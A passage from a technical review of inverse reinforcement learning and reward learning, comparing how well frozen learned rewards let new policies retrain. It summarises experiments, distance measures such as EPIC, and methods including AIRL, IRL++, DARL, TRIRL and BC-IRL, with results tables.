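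Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running fast and loses some for effort. The researchers learned each reward from 2,000 comparisons, collected over 50 rounds. They varied the original policy's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps, so it trained for between 20,000 and 160,000 steps per round. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each, making 50 retraining runs.

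The longer training made the original policies better and the new policies worse. Looking only at the original policies would have led an engineer to choose the wrong setting. (The five runs on one reward share that reward's errors, so the evidence is closer to ten independent results per setting than to fifty.)

McKinney and colleagues think the choice of clips was the cause. With 8 million steps, the original policy was soon running well, so most comparisons were between two good clips. With 1 million steps, the clips covered everything from bad to good. A reward fitted mostly to good running may give poor guidance to a robot that can't yet run. The researchers did not test this explanation by rebalancing the clips. Expert demonstrations are even more one-sided, although IRL also uses data from the learner.

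It is also unclear whether the HalfCheetah result was a trap or a wrong optimum, because McKinney and colleagues report only true returns for the new policies. The robots may have got stuck because the reward did not lead them from stumbling to running, or they may have found some odd movement that scored higher than running under the frozen reward. Scoring the original policies under the frozen rewards would have helped to tell which happened.

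A second, clearer experiment used a 20-by-20 grid divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. The researchers computed the new policies from the known dynamics, with a small bonus for randomness, so weak exploration could not cause a failure. Some of the new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero.

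In these failures, the learned reward had the wrong optimum. The original policies had mostly stayed in the inside room, so the comparisons contained little information about the outside room. The reward network gave some outside cells values that were too high, and when one of these exceeded every value inside, the best policy under the learned reward went to that cell.

Averaging five reward networks, each trained on a different resampling of the comparisons, removed the failure. Every new policy then did at least as well as its original, while the original policies hardly changed. Averaging may have helped by shrinking the largest errors. If the errors in 200 outside cells were independent and bell-shaped, the largest would typically be about 2.7 standard deviations above the average. Averaging five independent networks divides the standard deviation by √5, so the largest error would fall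 to about 1.2 of the old standard deviations.

In a smaller grid with a single goal, how long the original policy was trained made no clear difference to retraining. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the original policy in this simple setting either finds the best behaviour or fails completely, which makes a gradual decline like the one in HalfCheetah unlikely.

### Frozen rewards in Atari games

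In an earlier test, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, 2018) used demonstrations to give a DQN-based agent a starting policy for nine games, then learned a reward from preferences while the agent played. In some versions they also generated comparisons automatically, counting a demonstration as better than a clip of the early agent. They then froze the reward from the most successful run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

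The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside the reward, even though a finished reward ought to make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Ibarz and colleagues had chosen these three games because they are hard to explore, so a natural guess is that the new agent got stuck in traps.

Ibarz and colleagues plotted the learned and true returns during retraining for three games, with one run each. The learned return rose while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found loopholes that earned it more learned reward for worse play. This suggests that the learned reward has the wrong optima, but the researchers would have needed to score the original agent under the frozen reward to be sure that good play did not earn even more.

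While the agent and the reward train together, labellers can penalise a loophole as soon as the agent starts using it. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in performance during joint training, but found persistent exploitation only with frozen rewards. Joint training had a different problem when people supplied the labels, because they tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent repeated fruitless behaviour.

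### New seeds and longer training

Some rewards pass the test. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts with flawed hand-written rewards and learns a correction from simulated preferences. One task is insulin dosing for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, where the hand-written reward puts the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health. Other tasks include controlling self-driving cars on a motorway and setting lockdown rules in a pandemic.

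New policies trained on the repaired rewards with three different seeds came close to the best possible performance in all three tasks. When training ran longer than it had during reward repair, performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually deteriorated in glucose monitoring.

When a policy reaches good behaviour and then leaves it, longer training most likely found worse behaviour with a higher learned score. The policy did not get stuck before reaching good behaviour. But the published curves show only the true return, so they can't confirm that the learned score rose, and long training runs can also become unstable for other reasons.

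Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. This advice is awkward for anyone who wants to use the reward with a different algorithm or in a new environment, where the same number of steps may optimize the policy much less or much more. A reward can also pass a retraining test with a fixed number of steps but fail one with more steps.

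### Measuring the distance between rewards

Retraining takes a lot of compute, and it tests a reward only in the environment used for the test. Gleave and colleagues give an example with three states. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. A new policy trained on this reward correctly goes to A. If A later becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, the user's last choice.

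Researchers who know the true reward can compare it with the learned one without training a new policy. The simplest way is to plot the learned return against the true return for many stretches of play. Ibarz and colleagues did this for an agent trained together with its reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, the reward learned from simulated labels matched the true one reasonably well, yet retraining on a frozen reward failed in the same game. A plot of the original agent's play can't show loopholes that agent never visited.

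Gleave and colleagues developed a more systematic measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first removes potential-based shaping by replacing each reward with

C(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + E[γr(s', A, S') − r(s, A, S') − γr(S, A, S')],

where S, A and S' are a state, an action and a next state drawn independently at random. Raising the potential of s lowers the first term and raises the third by the same amount, so the change cancels. The potential of s' cancels in a similar way. The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of moves, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale and shaping, and 1 for exact opposites.

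They also proved that following the learned reward's best policy loses at most 16K‖r‖D/(1 − γ) of the true return, where D is the distance, ‖r‖ is the size of the true reward and K measures how well the sample covers the moves that the best policies make. K is at least 1, so with γ = 0.99 the limit is at least 1,600D‖r‖, which is loose unless D is tiny.

In the maze, a reward's distance from the true reward was a good predictor of how well new policies trained on it would do. Measured on moves sampled from a random policy, the distance was 0.036 for a reward fitted directly to the true values, and new policies trained on that reward did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. The two AIRL rewards had distances of 0.57 and 0.78.

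But the result depends on which moves are in the sample. Mirage, a reward built to demonstrate this, is identical to the true one except for a larger reward at a spot on the wrong side of the wall. A random policy rarely goes there, so the distance measured on its moves was only 0.017, less than half that of the directly fitted reward. Yet new policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4, as badly as with AIRL. When the sample mixed expert and random moves, the distance rose to 0.40.

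Even with a good sample, EPIC cannot detect a trap. In the 30-step corridor, the bonus of 0.05 in cells −1 and −2 traps the learner, while a penalty of 0.05 in the same cells nearly doubles its chance of reaching the goal. With equal weight on each cell from −20 to +20, both altered rewards are at an EPIC distance of 0.0035 from the true reward. Shaping with −V* rewards a new learner for walking away from the bowl, yet the shaped reward is at a distance of zero because EPIC removes shaping by design.

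Later work improved on other aspects of EPIC. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, including on impossible moves such as a jump across the maze, and that the values there are inaccurate. Calculating EPIC exactly requires considering every possible transition, which is feasible only in small environments, according to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025).

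*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows that EPIC does not bound the worst-case loss once the comparison includes policies that are not optimal. The paper's own family of distances bounds that loss from above and below, but calculating them requires knowing the dynamics. Skalse and Abate used a distance from this family to study wrong models of the expert's choices. The upper bound applies to the true return lost by switching to a policy with a higher learned score. A trapped learner fails to make such a switch, so even these distances don't show whether a new policy will reach the goal.

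### Inspecting what the reward responds to

Outside a benchmark, there is usually no true reward to compare with. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, examined the reward network itself. They used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, to guess what the network had learned, and then tested the guess on altered images.

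In one grid world, the goal appeared in one of two corners and the agent earned 1 for covering it. The researchers fitted a network to the true rewards along an expert's path. The network was accurate on that path, but its saliency map suggested that its output depended on whether any goal was visible, not on whether the agent had reached one. The network predicted a reward close to 1 when they deleted the goal from the image, and almost 0 when they added a second goal and the agent reached the first.

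Despite this seemingly serious flaw, new policies trained on the reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward, even in a version with two goals. Covering one goal still earned more reward than covering neither, so the agent had the right incentive. The reward would fail if the environment contained an object that removed the goals, because the agent could then earn reward by touching it.

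Saliency maps can therefore reveal what affects a reward without showing whether it will affect a policy. Finding a flaw also requires someone to think of the right altered image. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) addresses this by generating altered trajectories automatically. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) simplified rewards into equivalent ones before plotting them, and found that the results were often much easier to understand. But a simplification that removes shaping may also remove the feature that would trap a new learner.

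A plot can also make a noisy reward look worse than it is. In the Atari game Seaquest, Michaud and colleagues found that their reward network had learned to rely on the score display. (Ibarz and colleagues had blacked out the score in their games to prevent this.) When Michaud and colleagues removed the display, the network's output became much noisier, but a policy trained on this noisy reward scored roughly as well in the game as one trained on the true reward.

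## Reducing artefacts while the reward is being learned

An engineer who plans to train new policies on a learned reward can try to reduce its artefacts while fitting it. One way is to restrict what the reward can depend on. Other methods train the discriminator on more of the poor behaviour typical of a policy early in training, smooth the discriminator's output, or limit how much the reward can change in one update.

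### A reward that depends only on the state

In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) split AIRL's learned function f into a reward g(s) and a shaping term γh(s') − h(s), because a shaped reward can fail when the dynamics change. They transfer only g(s) to the new environment.

Suppose a discriminator in the five-cell corridor receives only the robot's cell and action, and has learned the advantage. "Right" earns 0 in every cell and "left" earns a negative number. A technician then wires the motors backwards, so "right" moves the robot left. In cell 1, "right" now pushes the robot against the wall and still earns 0. Reaching the bowl takes four "left" actions, which together earn about −4.9. The best policy under the learned reward is therefore to stay at the wall. A reward that depends only on the robot's cell avoids this, because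 the bowl is worth 10 whichever action brought the robot there.

The shaping would still have worked after the rewiring if the engineer had computed it from the cell where the robot actually lands. A push at the wall would then lose 0.73 and a step towards the bowl would earn 0, as before. The shaping fails because a network that receives only the state and action has to learn where each action leads, and what it learned is no longer correct after the rewiring.

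Fu, Luo and Levine prove that if the true reward depends only on the state and the states are sufficiently connected (which they call the decomposability condition), a state-only reward that explains the expert's behaviour equals the true one up to a constant. The proof starts from the fact that two such rewards can differ only by shaping with some potential Φ. Neither reward depends on the action, so Φ must have the same value in every state the robot can reach in one move from a given state.

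In the corridor, a robot in cell 2 can move to cell 1 or 3, and a robot in cell 4 can move to cell 3 or 5, so Φ is equal in cells 1, 3 and 5. A robot in cell 3 can move to cell 2 or 4, so Φ is equal in those two cells. Because of the wall, a robot in cell 1 can either stay there or move to cell 2, so Φ is also equal in cells 1 and 2. Φ is therefore the same in every cell, and the shaping only adds a constant to the reward. Without the wall, the odd and even cells could have different potentials, as the black and white tiles did on the chessboard.

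AIRL's guarantee also requires deterministic moves and an exact match with the expert. Under these conditions, h equals the optimal value function up to a constant. Kang points out that once the learner matches the expert, the discriminator no longer has to learn the advantage. The difficult part is dividing it correctly between g and h.

If the new task ends at the goal, the leftover constant in g can make wandering better than finishing.

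Removing the shaping can also make the reward harder to learn from. In the corridor, f guides the robot at every step, while g is zero until the robot reaches the bowl. An engineer could keep h as guidance without changing the best policy, but h describes the value of each state in the old environment and may steer the learner towards a route that no longer exists.

### AIRL's transfer tests

The first test used small random environments with 16 states and four actions, where the true reward was 1 for any action in one particular state. AIRL's state-only version recovered this reward, while a version that also received the action learned a shaped advantage. Fu, Luo and Levine then changed the dynamics and used an exact solver to compute the best policy for each learned reward. The policy from the state-only reward was optimal, while the policy from the other reward did only slightly better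 than random moves. Because the solver was exact, weak exploration cannot explain the poor result.

They also trained new policies by trial and error in a physics simulator. In one task, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. The route went around the left side of a wall while AIRL learned the reward, and around the right side afterwards. Only policies trained on the state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Rewards that also depended on the action encouraged the old route, which the wall now blocked.

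The other task used a four-legged "ant" that had learned to run forwards. The researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs before training a new policy. With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn and crawl forwards on its hind legs, and the other methods failed to move it forwards at all.

| Method | Score with the disabled ant |
|---|---|
| New policy, true reward | 315.5 |
| New policy, AIRL state-only reward | 130.3 |
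| New policy, GAN-GCL state-only reward | −43.4 |
| New policy, GAN-GCL state-and-action reward | −44.8 |
| GAIL's original policy, no retraining | −58.8 |

GAN-GCL is an adversarial method that classifies whole trajectories instead of single moves. It is a weak comparison because it learned poorly even in the original environments. AIRL's state-and-action version is a better comparison because it differs from the state-only version only in the reward's inputs.

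Restricting the reward to states can hurt performance when the true reward depends on actions. On HalfCheetah without transfer, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a state-and-action reward and 891.9 with a state-only reward, while the expert scored 1,811.2. HalfCheetah's true reward penalises effort, which a state-only reward cannot represent directly, though this may not explain the whole difference.

The maze result has not held up well. Gleave and colleagues trained new policies on AIRL's state-only reward in a similar maze, and the policies failed. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that training matches the expert exactly, because no real training run does.

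### Why small policy updates weaken the retraining guarantee

Older IRL methods solve the reinforcement-learning problem completely after each reward update. If the resulting policy matches the expert, this shows that training from scratch on that reward can produce good behaviour, at least with the same solver. GAIL and AIRL improve the existing policy only slightly after each reward update, which saves a great deal of interaction with the environment. However, they never train a policy from scratch on the current reward, so they don't show whether doing so would work.

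In the earlier fork example, the expert takes corridors A and B equally often. If the learner takes A slightly too often, the discriminator raises the reward for B. The learner shifts a little towards B, and soon the discriminator raises the reward for A. The learner can stay close to an even split because it responds to a long series of these alternating rewards. But any one of them may favour a single corridor, and a new policy trained on it for long enough would take that corridor nearly every time.

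Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) found in *EvIL* that this problem occurs in practice as well as in theory. They ran a GAIL-style method on several simulated robots with 100 expert trajectories per task, then trained new policies from scratch on the final rewards. In Ant, the new policies ended with negative scores. In Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, they stopped improving well below the expert's level, even though the environment had not changed.

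Sapora and colleagues suggest that these policies may be stuck in local minima and never recover, though wrong optima could also explain the results.

The older guarantee only covers a solver that can find the best policy, so it did not help the DQN in the household experiment. The DQN failed even though Q-iteration had solved every step during reward learning. Sapora and colleagues make the related point that even classical methods have no mechanism for favouring rewards that are easy to learn from. They address this by evolving a shaping term after the reward has been learned.

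### IRL++

To fix the reward itself, Sapora and colleagues combined several changes to GAIL-style training and called the result IRL++.

- A buffer stores trajectories from all past policies, and each discriminator trains on the full history, which limits forgetting.
- Five discriminators train in parallel, each with data from its own learner, and their average serves as the reward. The learners visit different states, so the average gives useful feedback over a larger area. It also reduces the effect of one discriminator giving too high a score to a place its learner never visited, much as averaging helped with rewards learned from preferences.
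- Now and then, the method replaces a learner with a new one that starts from random parameters. This happens often at the beginning and becomes steadily rarer.

The resets address the retraining problem most directly. A mature learner no longer makes beginner's mistakes, so a discriminator trained only on recent behaviour does not learn to score them. Each reset starts a new policy that makes those mistakes again, which puts them back into the training data. The early part of an IRL++ run therefore somewhat resembles the older methods, without the computation needed to solve every step completely.

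New policies trained on the IRL++ rewards did much better than those trained on the standard rewards, given enough time. Learning was still slow in Walker and Ant. IRL++ also did better than behavioural cloning when Sapora and colleagues made 5% of the robot's actions random, or changed the lengths of its limbs and the range of its joints.

They then measured how much each change contributed in Ant. The table gives the correlation between the learned and true rewards at the end of reward learning.

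| Version | One learner | Five learners |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Standard IRL with an L2 penalty | −0.06 | 0.27 |
| Standard IRL with the buffer | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Standard IRL with resets | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| IRL++ | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| IRL++ without the L2 penalty | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| IRL++ without the buffer | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| IRL++ with a larger reward network | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| IRL++ without resets | 0.10 | 0.25 |

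The L2 penalty discourages large values in the reward network. With five learners, resets alone raise the correlation from 0.14 to 0.63, nearly as high as with the full method. Removing resets from IRL++ lowers it to 0.25. The buffer also helps, but much less. A larger network makes the reward worse, so lack of capacity does not explain why the standard reward was poor.

A correlation is only indirect evidence about retraining, because a tiny artefact can trap a learner while barely lowering the correlation. Sapora and colleagues also calculated the correlations on states that the learner visited. If resets made those states more varied, the correlations may not be comparable between versions.

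### Smoothing the discriminator

A gradient penalty is a term added to the discriminator's loss that penalises outputs that change too steeply with the input. Without it, the discriminator can learn a sharp boundary around the expert's data and give similar states very different scores. Sapora and colleagues used a gradient penalty to stabilise training, but their table does not isolate its effect.

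A penalty on steepness should suppress strong speckles, but it is poorly suited to removing the small artefacts that trap a learner. In the long corridor, the artefact rises by 0.05 from one cell to the next, while the true reward rises by 10 at the goal. A limit strict enough to flatten the artefact would flatten the goal far more. The smoothed goal might still be useful, because the learner could follow the gentle slope towards it. But if reaching the goal ends the episode, the learner may learn to stay on the slope and collect its reward repeatedly.

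Another way to restrict the discriminator is an information bottleneck, which limits how much one of the network's middle layers reveals about the input (their mutual information). The discriminator then has to classify behaviour without relying on every small detail. This helps the learner because a discriminator that perfectly separates demonstrations from the learner's attempts gives little indication of which attempts are slightly better. *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026) says the bottleneck's purpose is to keep the gradients informative.

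The best-known version of this bottleneck is VAIL (variational adversarial imitation learning; Peng et al., 2019). But like other general-purpose regularisation, a bottleneck may not stop a discriminator from recognising demonstrations by the layout of irrelevant blocks on a table.

### Averaging discriminators from different stages of training

Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, tested whether a discriminator loses its ability to score an unskilled policy. They trained GAIL on HalfCheetah and saved the discriminator every five iterations. They also trained a policy on the true reward and recorded its behaviour as it improved from random movement to fast running. They then scored each stage of this recording with each saved discriminator.

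The early discriminators were better at recognising that poor behaviour came from the learner. The final ones could not do this reliably and gave poor running a higher reward than good running. A new policy that starts out running poorly would therefore receive misleading rewards.

DARL (dynamics-agnostic discriminator-ensemble reward learning) saves copies of its discriminator during training and averages the rewards they give. Saving one every five iterations over 500 iterations gives about a hundred discriminators.

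In the corridor from the discussion of frozen discriminators, a discriminator trained against a perfect imitator gives a reward −log(1 − D) of 0.69 in every cell, so it offers no direction. Averaging this reward with the one from the discriminator trained against the random learner gives 0.50, 0.62, 0.82, 1.27 and 1.76 for cells 1 to 5, so the reward rises all the way to the bowl. But averaging does not remove the bias towards staying alive. If the bowl ends the episode, a robot in cell 3 earns about 2.9 by finishing and 10.6 by shuttling between cells 4 and 3 forever.

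DARL is also designed to stop the discriminator from learning where actions lead, which was the problem in the rewired corridor. One network compresses the state and another compresses the action, and the discriminator sees only the compressed versions. Another network learns to predict the next state from these versions. The compressing networks learn to make this prediction fail while keeping the information the discriminator needs.

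Unlike AIRL's state-only version, DARL can still represent a reward that penalises actions. But useful information can also predict the next state. A robot's current cell shows whether it has reached the bowl, but also narrows down where the robot can be one step later. The engineer therefore has to choose how strongly to penalise successful predictions. In Luo and colleagues' tests on HalfCheetah, too weak a penalty left information about the dynamics in the reward, and too strong a penalty removed information the reward needed.

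The rewards were tested by training new policies under changed gravity, with its strength chosen at random for each episode. The test measured reward consistency, the share of policy updates for which the learned return and the true return moved in the same direction. Reward consistency would be about 0.5 if the two returns moved independently and were equally likely to go up or down.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
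|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARL | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| GAIL | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| GAIL with a buffer of past behaviour | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| VAIL | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.69 |

DARL's new policies performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward and learned faster. The other rewards did not produce successful policies. The buffer and the bottleneck each raised GAIL's consistency in three of the four tasks but lowered it in HalfCheetah, so neither reliably helped on its own.

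One weakness of reward consistency is that it tests each reward on the policies that reward produced, so different rewards are tested on different policies. A learner that keeps improving makes many large updates in a clear direction, while one that has stalled makes small updates that go up and down by chance. DARL's high values may therefore reflect its success at training policies as well as the accuracy of its reward. The true returns of the new policies are stronger evidence.

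In HalfCheetah, DARL's penalty on predicting the next state and its ensemble both contributed to transfer. Without the penalty, new policies learned in the original environment but not after the gravity changed. Larger ensembles generally did better.

### Limiting each change to the reward

In reinforcement learning, a trust region limits how far a policy can move in one update, because the update uses data from the old policy, which become less reliable as the policy changes. Two recent methods use the same idea to make IRL more stable.

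*Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) limits how much the reward changes. Suppose the expert takes corridor A in 70% of demonstrations and the current reward treats A and B equally. The average log-likelihood of the expert's choices is −0.69. The gradient correctly indicates that A should have a higher reward, and an approximation that keeps the old policy fixed predicts that raising A's reward by 3 would improve the log-likelihood to −0.09. It would actually fall to −0.95, because a learner with that reward would take A 95% of the time. Raising A's reward by only 0.85 would improve the log-likelihood to −0.61.

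Their framework, TRRO, calculates a lower bound on the new likelihood from this approximation and the size of the change in the reward. Raising the bound at each step guarantees that the likelihood never falls. The practical version, PIRO, replaces the very small steps that the theory requires with adaptive ones. Chen and colleagues report that PIRO matches or outperforms earlier methods in recovering rewards and imitating experts, and that training is much more stable.

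The guarantee assumes that someone can compute the best policy for each reward exactly. It also covers only how well the reward explains the demonstrations, and a reward that explains them well may still be hard for a new policy to learn from.

Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, limit the change in the policy instead, and then adjust the reward to fit the policy. Their method, TRIRL, repeats four steps:

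1. Train a classifier on the expert's and learner's behaviour to estimate log(ρE / ρL).
2. Move the reward part of the way towards this estimate, multiplied by a constant β. If ε is the fraction of the way, the provisional reward is r̃ = (1 − ε)r + εβ log(ρE / ρL).
3. Improve the policy on r̃ without letting it move too far from the old policy.
4. Go back to the old reward and repeat the second step with a smaller fraction, ε / (1 + η).

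The number η measures how strongly the limit constrained the policy. If the limit had no effect, η is zero and the provisional reward is unchanged.

Suppose that, at the fork, the old reward treats A and B equally and the provisional reward favours A by 2. A learner that solved the problem completely would take A 88% of the time. If the limit stops it at 62%, η is 3, so the correction divides the change in the reward by 4. The final reward then favours A by 0.5, and under the maximum-entropy model the best policy for that reward takes A the same 62% of the time.

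The same correction works for longer tasks. Limiting the policy's movement has the same effect as training it without a limit on the reward

(r̃ + η log π_old) / (1 + η),

where π_old is the old policy. Because π_old was the best policy for the old reward r, log π_old is a soft advantage, which equals r plus potential-based shaping. The shaping does not affect the best policy, so the new policy is also the best one for (r̃ + ηr) / (1 + η), and this is the corrected reward. TRIRL therefore ends each step with a matching policy and reward, as the older methods do, without having to solve the whole problem again.

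Diwan and colleagues tested whether this makes retraining possible. They froze each reward and trained policies on it from scratch, using PPO with new random seeds. They also did this in changed environments, including AIRL's altered maze and disabled ant. Scores are scaled so that the expert gets about 1.

| Task | TRIRL original policy | TRIRL new policy | AIRL original policy | AIRL new policy |
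|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Hopper | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.12 |

| Changed environment | TRIRL new policy | AIRL new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Altered maze | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| Ant with disabled legs | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| HalfCheetah in a headwind | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| HalfCheetah in Martian gravity | 0.30 | −0.10 |

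TRIRL's new policies kept between 69% and 95% of the original policies' scores. AIRL's kept 78% in the maze but only about a fifth in the other tasks. Diwan and colleagues report that only a fraction of the AIRL runs reached a meaningful score, and results in the altered maze varied greatly. In the 2017 study, by contrast, AIRL's maze reward succeeded consistently. The two studies used different training algorithms and settings, so the difference has no single obvious cause.

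In Hopper, AIRL again produced a better original policy than TRIRL (0.68 against 0.49) but a less useful reward, since its new policy was much worse (0.12 against 0.36).

In Ant, TRIRL's score fell from 0.91 to 0.63 when a new policy was trained on the frozen reward. If the theory applied exactly, the original policy would be the best one for that reward under the maximum-entropy model, and a new policy that learned successfully would match it. The drop therefore means that either the reward and policy did not match exactly or PPO failed to find the best policy. A mismatch could arise because the classifier's estimates contain errors and because the version that performed best applies the policy limit separately in each state, which departs slightly from the theory.

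The retraining tests used a version of TRIRL whose reward is a weighted sum of encoded features. This restricts the reward much more than an ordinary neural network would, so some of the advantage over AIRL may come from the simpler reward rather than the trust region.

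## Optimising the reward for the learner that will be trained on it

IRL++ and TRIRL, like earlier methods, fit a reward by comparing the expert's behaviour with the learner's. A reward can do well on that comparison and still be hard to learn from. The alternative is to train a learner on the reward, measure how well or how fast it learns, and change the reward to improve the result.

### Adjusting the reward through one policy update

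BC-IRL (behavioural cloning IRL), which Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of the same name, does this one policy update at a time. Let θ be the policy's parameters and ψ the reward's. The policy first takes a step of size α in the direction that increases its expected reward:

θ' = θ + α E[Gₜ ∇θ ln π(aₜ | sₜ)], where Gₜ = Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ⁻¹ rψ(sₖ), summed over k > t.

Gₜ is the discounted reward that the learner collects after action aₜ, so the step makes an action more likely if a lot of reward followed it. The method then compares the updated policy with the expert, using the expert's action a in each demonstrated state s:

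L(ψ) = E[(πθ'(s) − a)²].

Behavioural cloning would reduce this error by changing the policy directly. BC-IRL changes only the reward. The error depends on ψ because θ' does, so the chain rule gives

∇ψ L = (∂L/∂θ') (∂θ'/∂ψ), with ∂θ'/∂ψ = α E[∇θ ln π(aₜ | sₜ) Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ⁻¹ ∇ψ rψ(sₖ)].

If taking an action more often would bring the learner closer to the expert, the reward update raises the reward of the states the learner reached after taking it.

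Suppose a robot at a junction can go left to cell W or right to cell A. When it goes right, its wheels slip 20% of the time and it lands in cell X instead. The expert always goes right, and in the few recorded demonstrations the wheels never slipped. The learner goes right half the time, and all rewards start at zero. The table shows the relative size of the first change to each cell's reward.

| Cell | Maximum-entropy IRL | BC-IRL |
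|---|---|---|
| A (right, no slip) | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| X (right, slip) | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| W (left) | −0.5 | −1.0 |

Maximum-entropy IRL lowers the reward of X because the learner goes there and the expert did not, whereas BC-IRL raises it because the learner got there by doing what the expert does. The methods differ in the same way when a learner is heading in the right direction but its random movements carry it to one side of the expert's path.

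However, BC-IRL gets no information from places the learner never visits. The spurious reward in the unopened cupboard would remain too, unless training the reward network on other places happened to change it. The method also needs the expert's actions, whereas Sapora and colleagues' discriminators needed only the states.

In practice, Szot and colleagues used PPO for the policy step and a reward that depends only on the state. They changed the reward after every policy update and kept training the same policy, because training a new one each time would take a lot of compute. BC-IRL therefore optimises the reward to improve the next update of a policy that is already partly trained. Neither BC-IRL nor GAIL tests whether a new policy could learn from scratch using the finished reward.

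The policy update must also be differentiable with respect to the reward. Szot and colleagues therefore exclude value-based methods, which use the reward to update value estimates and not the policy itself. The DQN from the household experiment is value-based, so BC-IRL in this form could not use it.

Some older methods also have two levels but a different goal. *Generalize and Guide* (2026) explains that meta-learning methods for IRL train on many tasks so that the reward can adapt quickly to a new task. Some of them learn a starting point from which one gradient step is enough. Szot and colleagues point out that, unlike BC-IRL, these methods need demonstrations of the new task.

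### A bowl and an X

Szot and colleagues first tested BC-IRL on a point that moves around a plane and has to reach a goal in the centre. They used four demonstrations of five steps each, one from each corner. During reward learning, the point started near the corners. They then froze each reward and used it to train new policies from starting positions that did not overlap with the earlier ones.

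BC-IRL's reward rose towards the goal from every direction. The maximum-entropy methods learned rewards that formed an X, high along the four demonstrated paths and uniformly low between them. An agent that starts between those paths gets almost no indication of which way to go.

The table gives the average squared distance from the goal at the end of an episode. GCL (guided cost learning) estimates the normalising constant Z from the learner's own trajectories, and f-IRL matches how often the expert and the learner visit each state. Exact MaxEnt divides the plane into a grid and computes Z in full. It has no original policy.

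| Method | Original policy | New policy, same starts | New policy, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Exact MaxEnt | – | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| GCL | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |

GCL's original policy did best, reaching the goal exactly, but a new policy trained on GCL's reward from the same starts ended up further from the goal than one trained on any other method's reward.

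Exact MaxEnt also does worse than BC-IRL, so poor estimates of Z can't fully explain the X. The maximum-entropy objective is satisfied once the learner visits the same places as the expert, and it doesn't require the reward to slope between those places.

The averages for AIRL and exact MaxEnt may exaggerate how often these methods fail. Szot and colleagues give AIRL's final distance from the goal, from new starts, as 0.53 ± 0.78 and describe the second number as a standard error over three runs. But with three runs and no negative distances, a standard error can't be larger than the average, so it is probably a standard deviation. If so, the numbers would fit two runs that ended about 0.08 from the goal, as in training, and one that ended about 1.43 away. Exact MaxEnt's 0.36 ± 0.62 would also fit two successes and one failure. The results for GCL and f-IRL vary much less, so those methods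 seem to have failed consistently.

AIRL's failure was also temporary. The new policies in the table trained for 5 million steps, as many as the reward learning took. When Szot and colleagues trained AIRL's new policies for 15 million steps, their average distance to the goal fell to 0.08. The goal lies where the four arms of the X meet, so a learner that wanders for long enough finds an arm and eventually the centre. By the definition used here, AIRL's reward was slow to learn from but had no permanent trap. BC-IRL's policies still ended closer to the goal (0.04), partly because the highest point of its reward was nearer the true centre.

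### An obstacle makes the advantage smaller

A simple bowl-shaped reward is right for an open plane. Szot and colleagues also tried a version with an obstacle between the start and the goal, where the reward has to lead the point around the obstacle. They used 100 demonstrations of 50 steps each.

| Method | Original policy | New policy, same starts | New policy, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
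| Exact MaxEnt | – | 1.07 | 0.83 |
| AIRL | 0.62 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| f-IRL | 0.41 | 0.61 | 1.53 |
| GCL | 1.30 | 2.02 | 2.01 |

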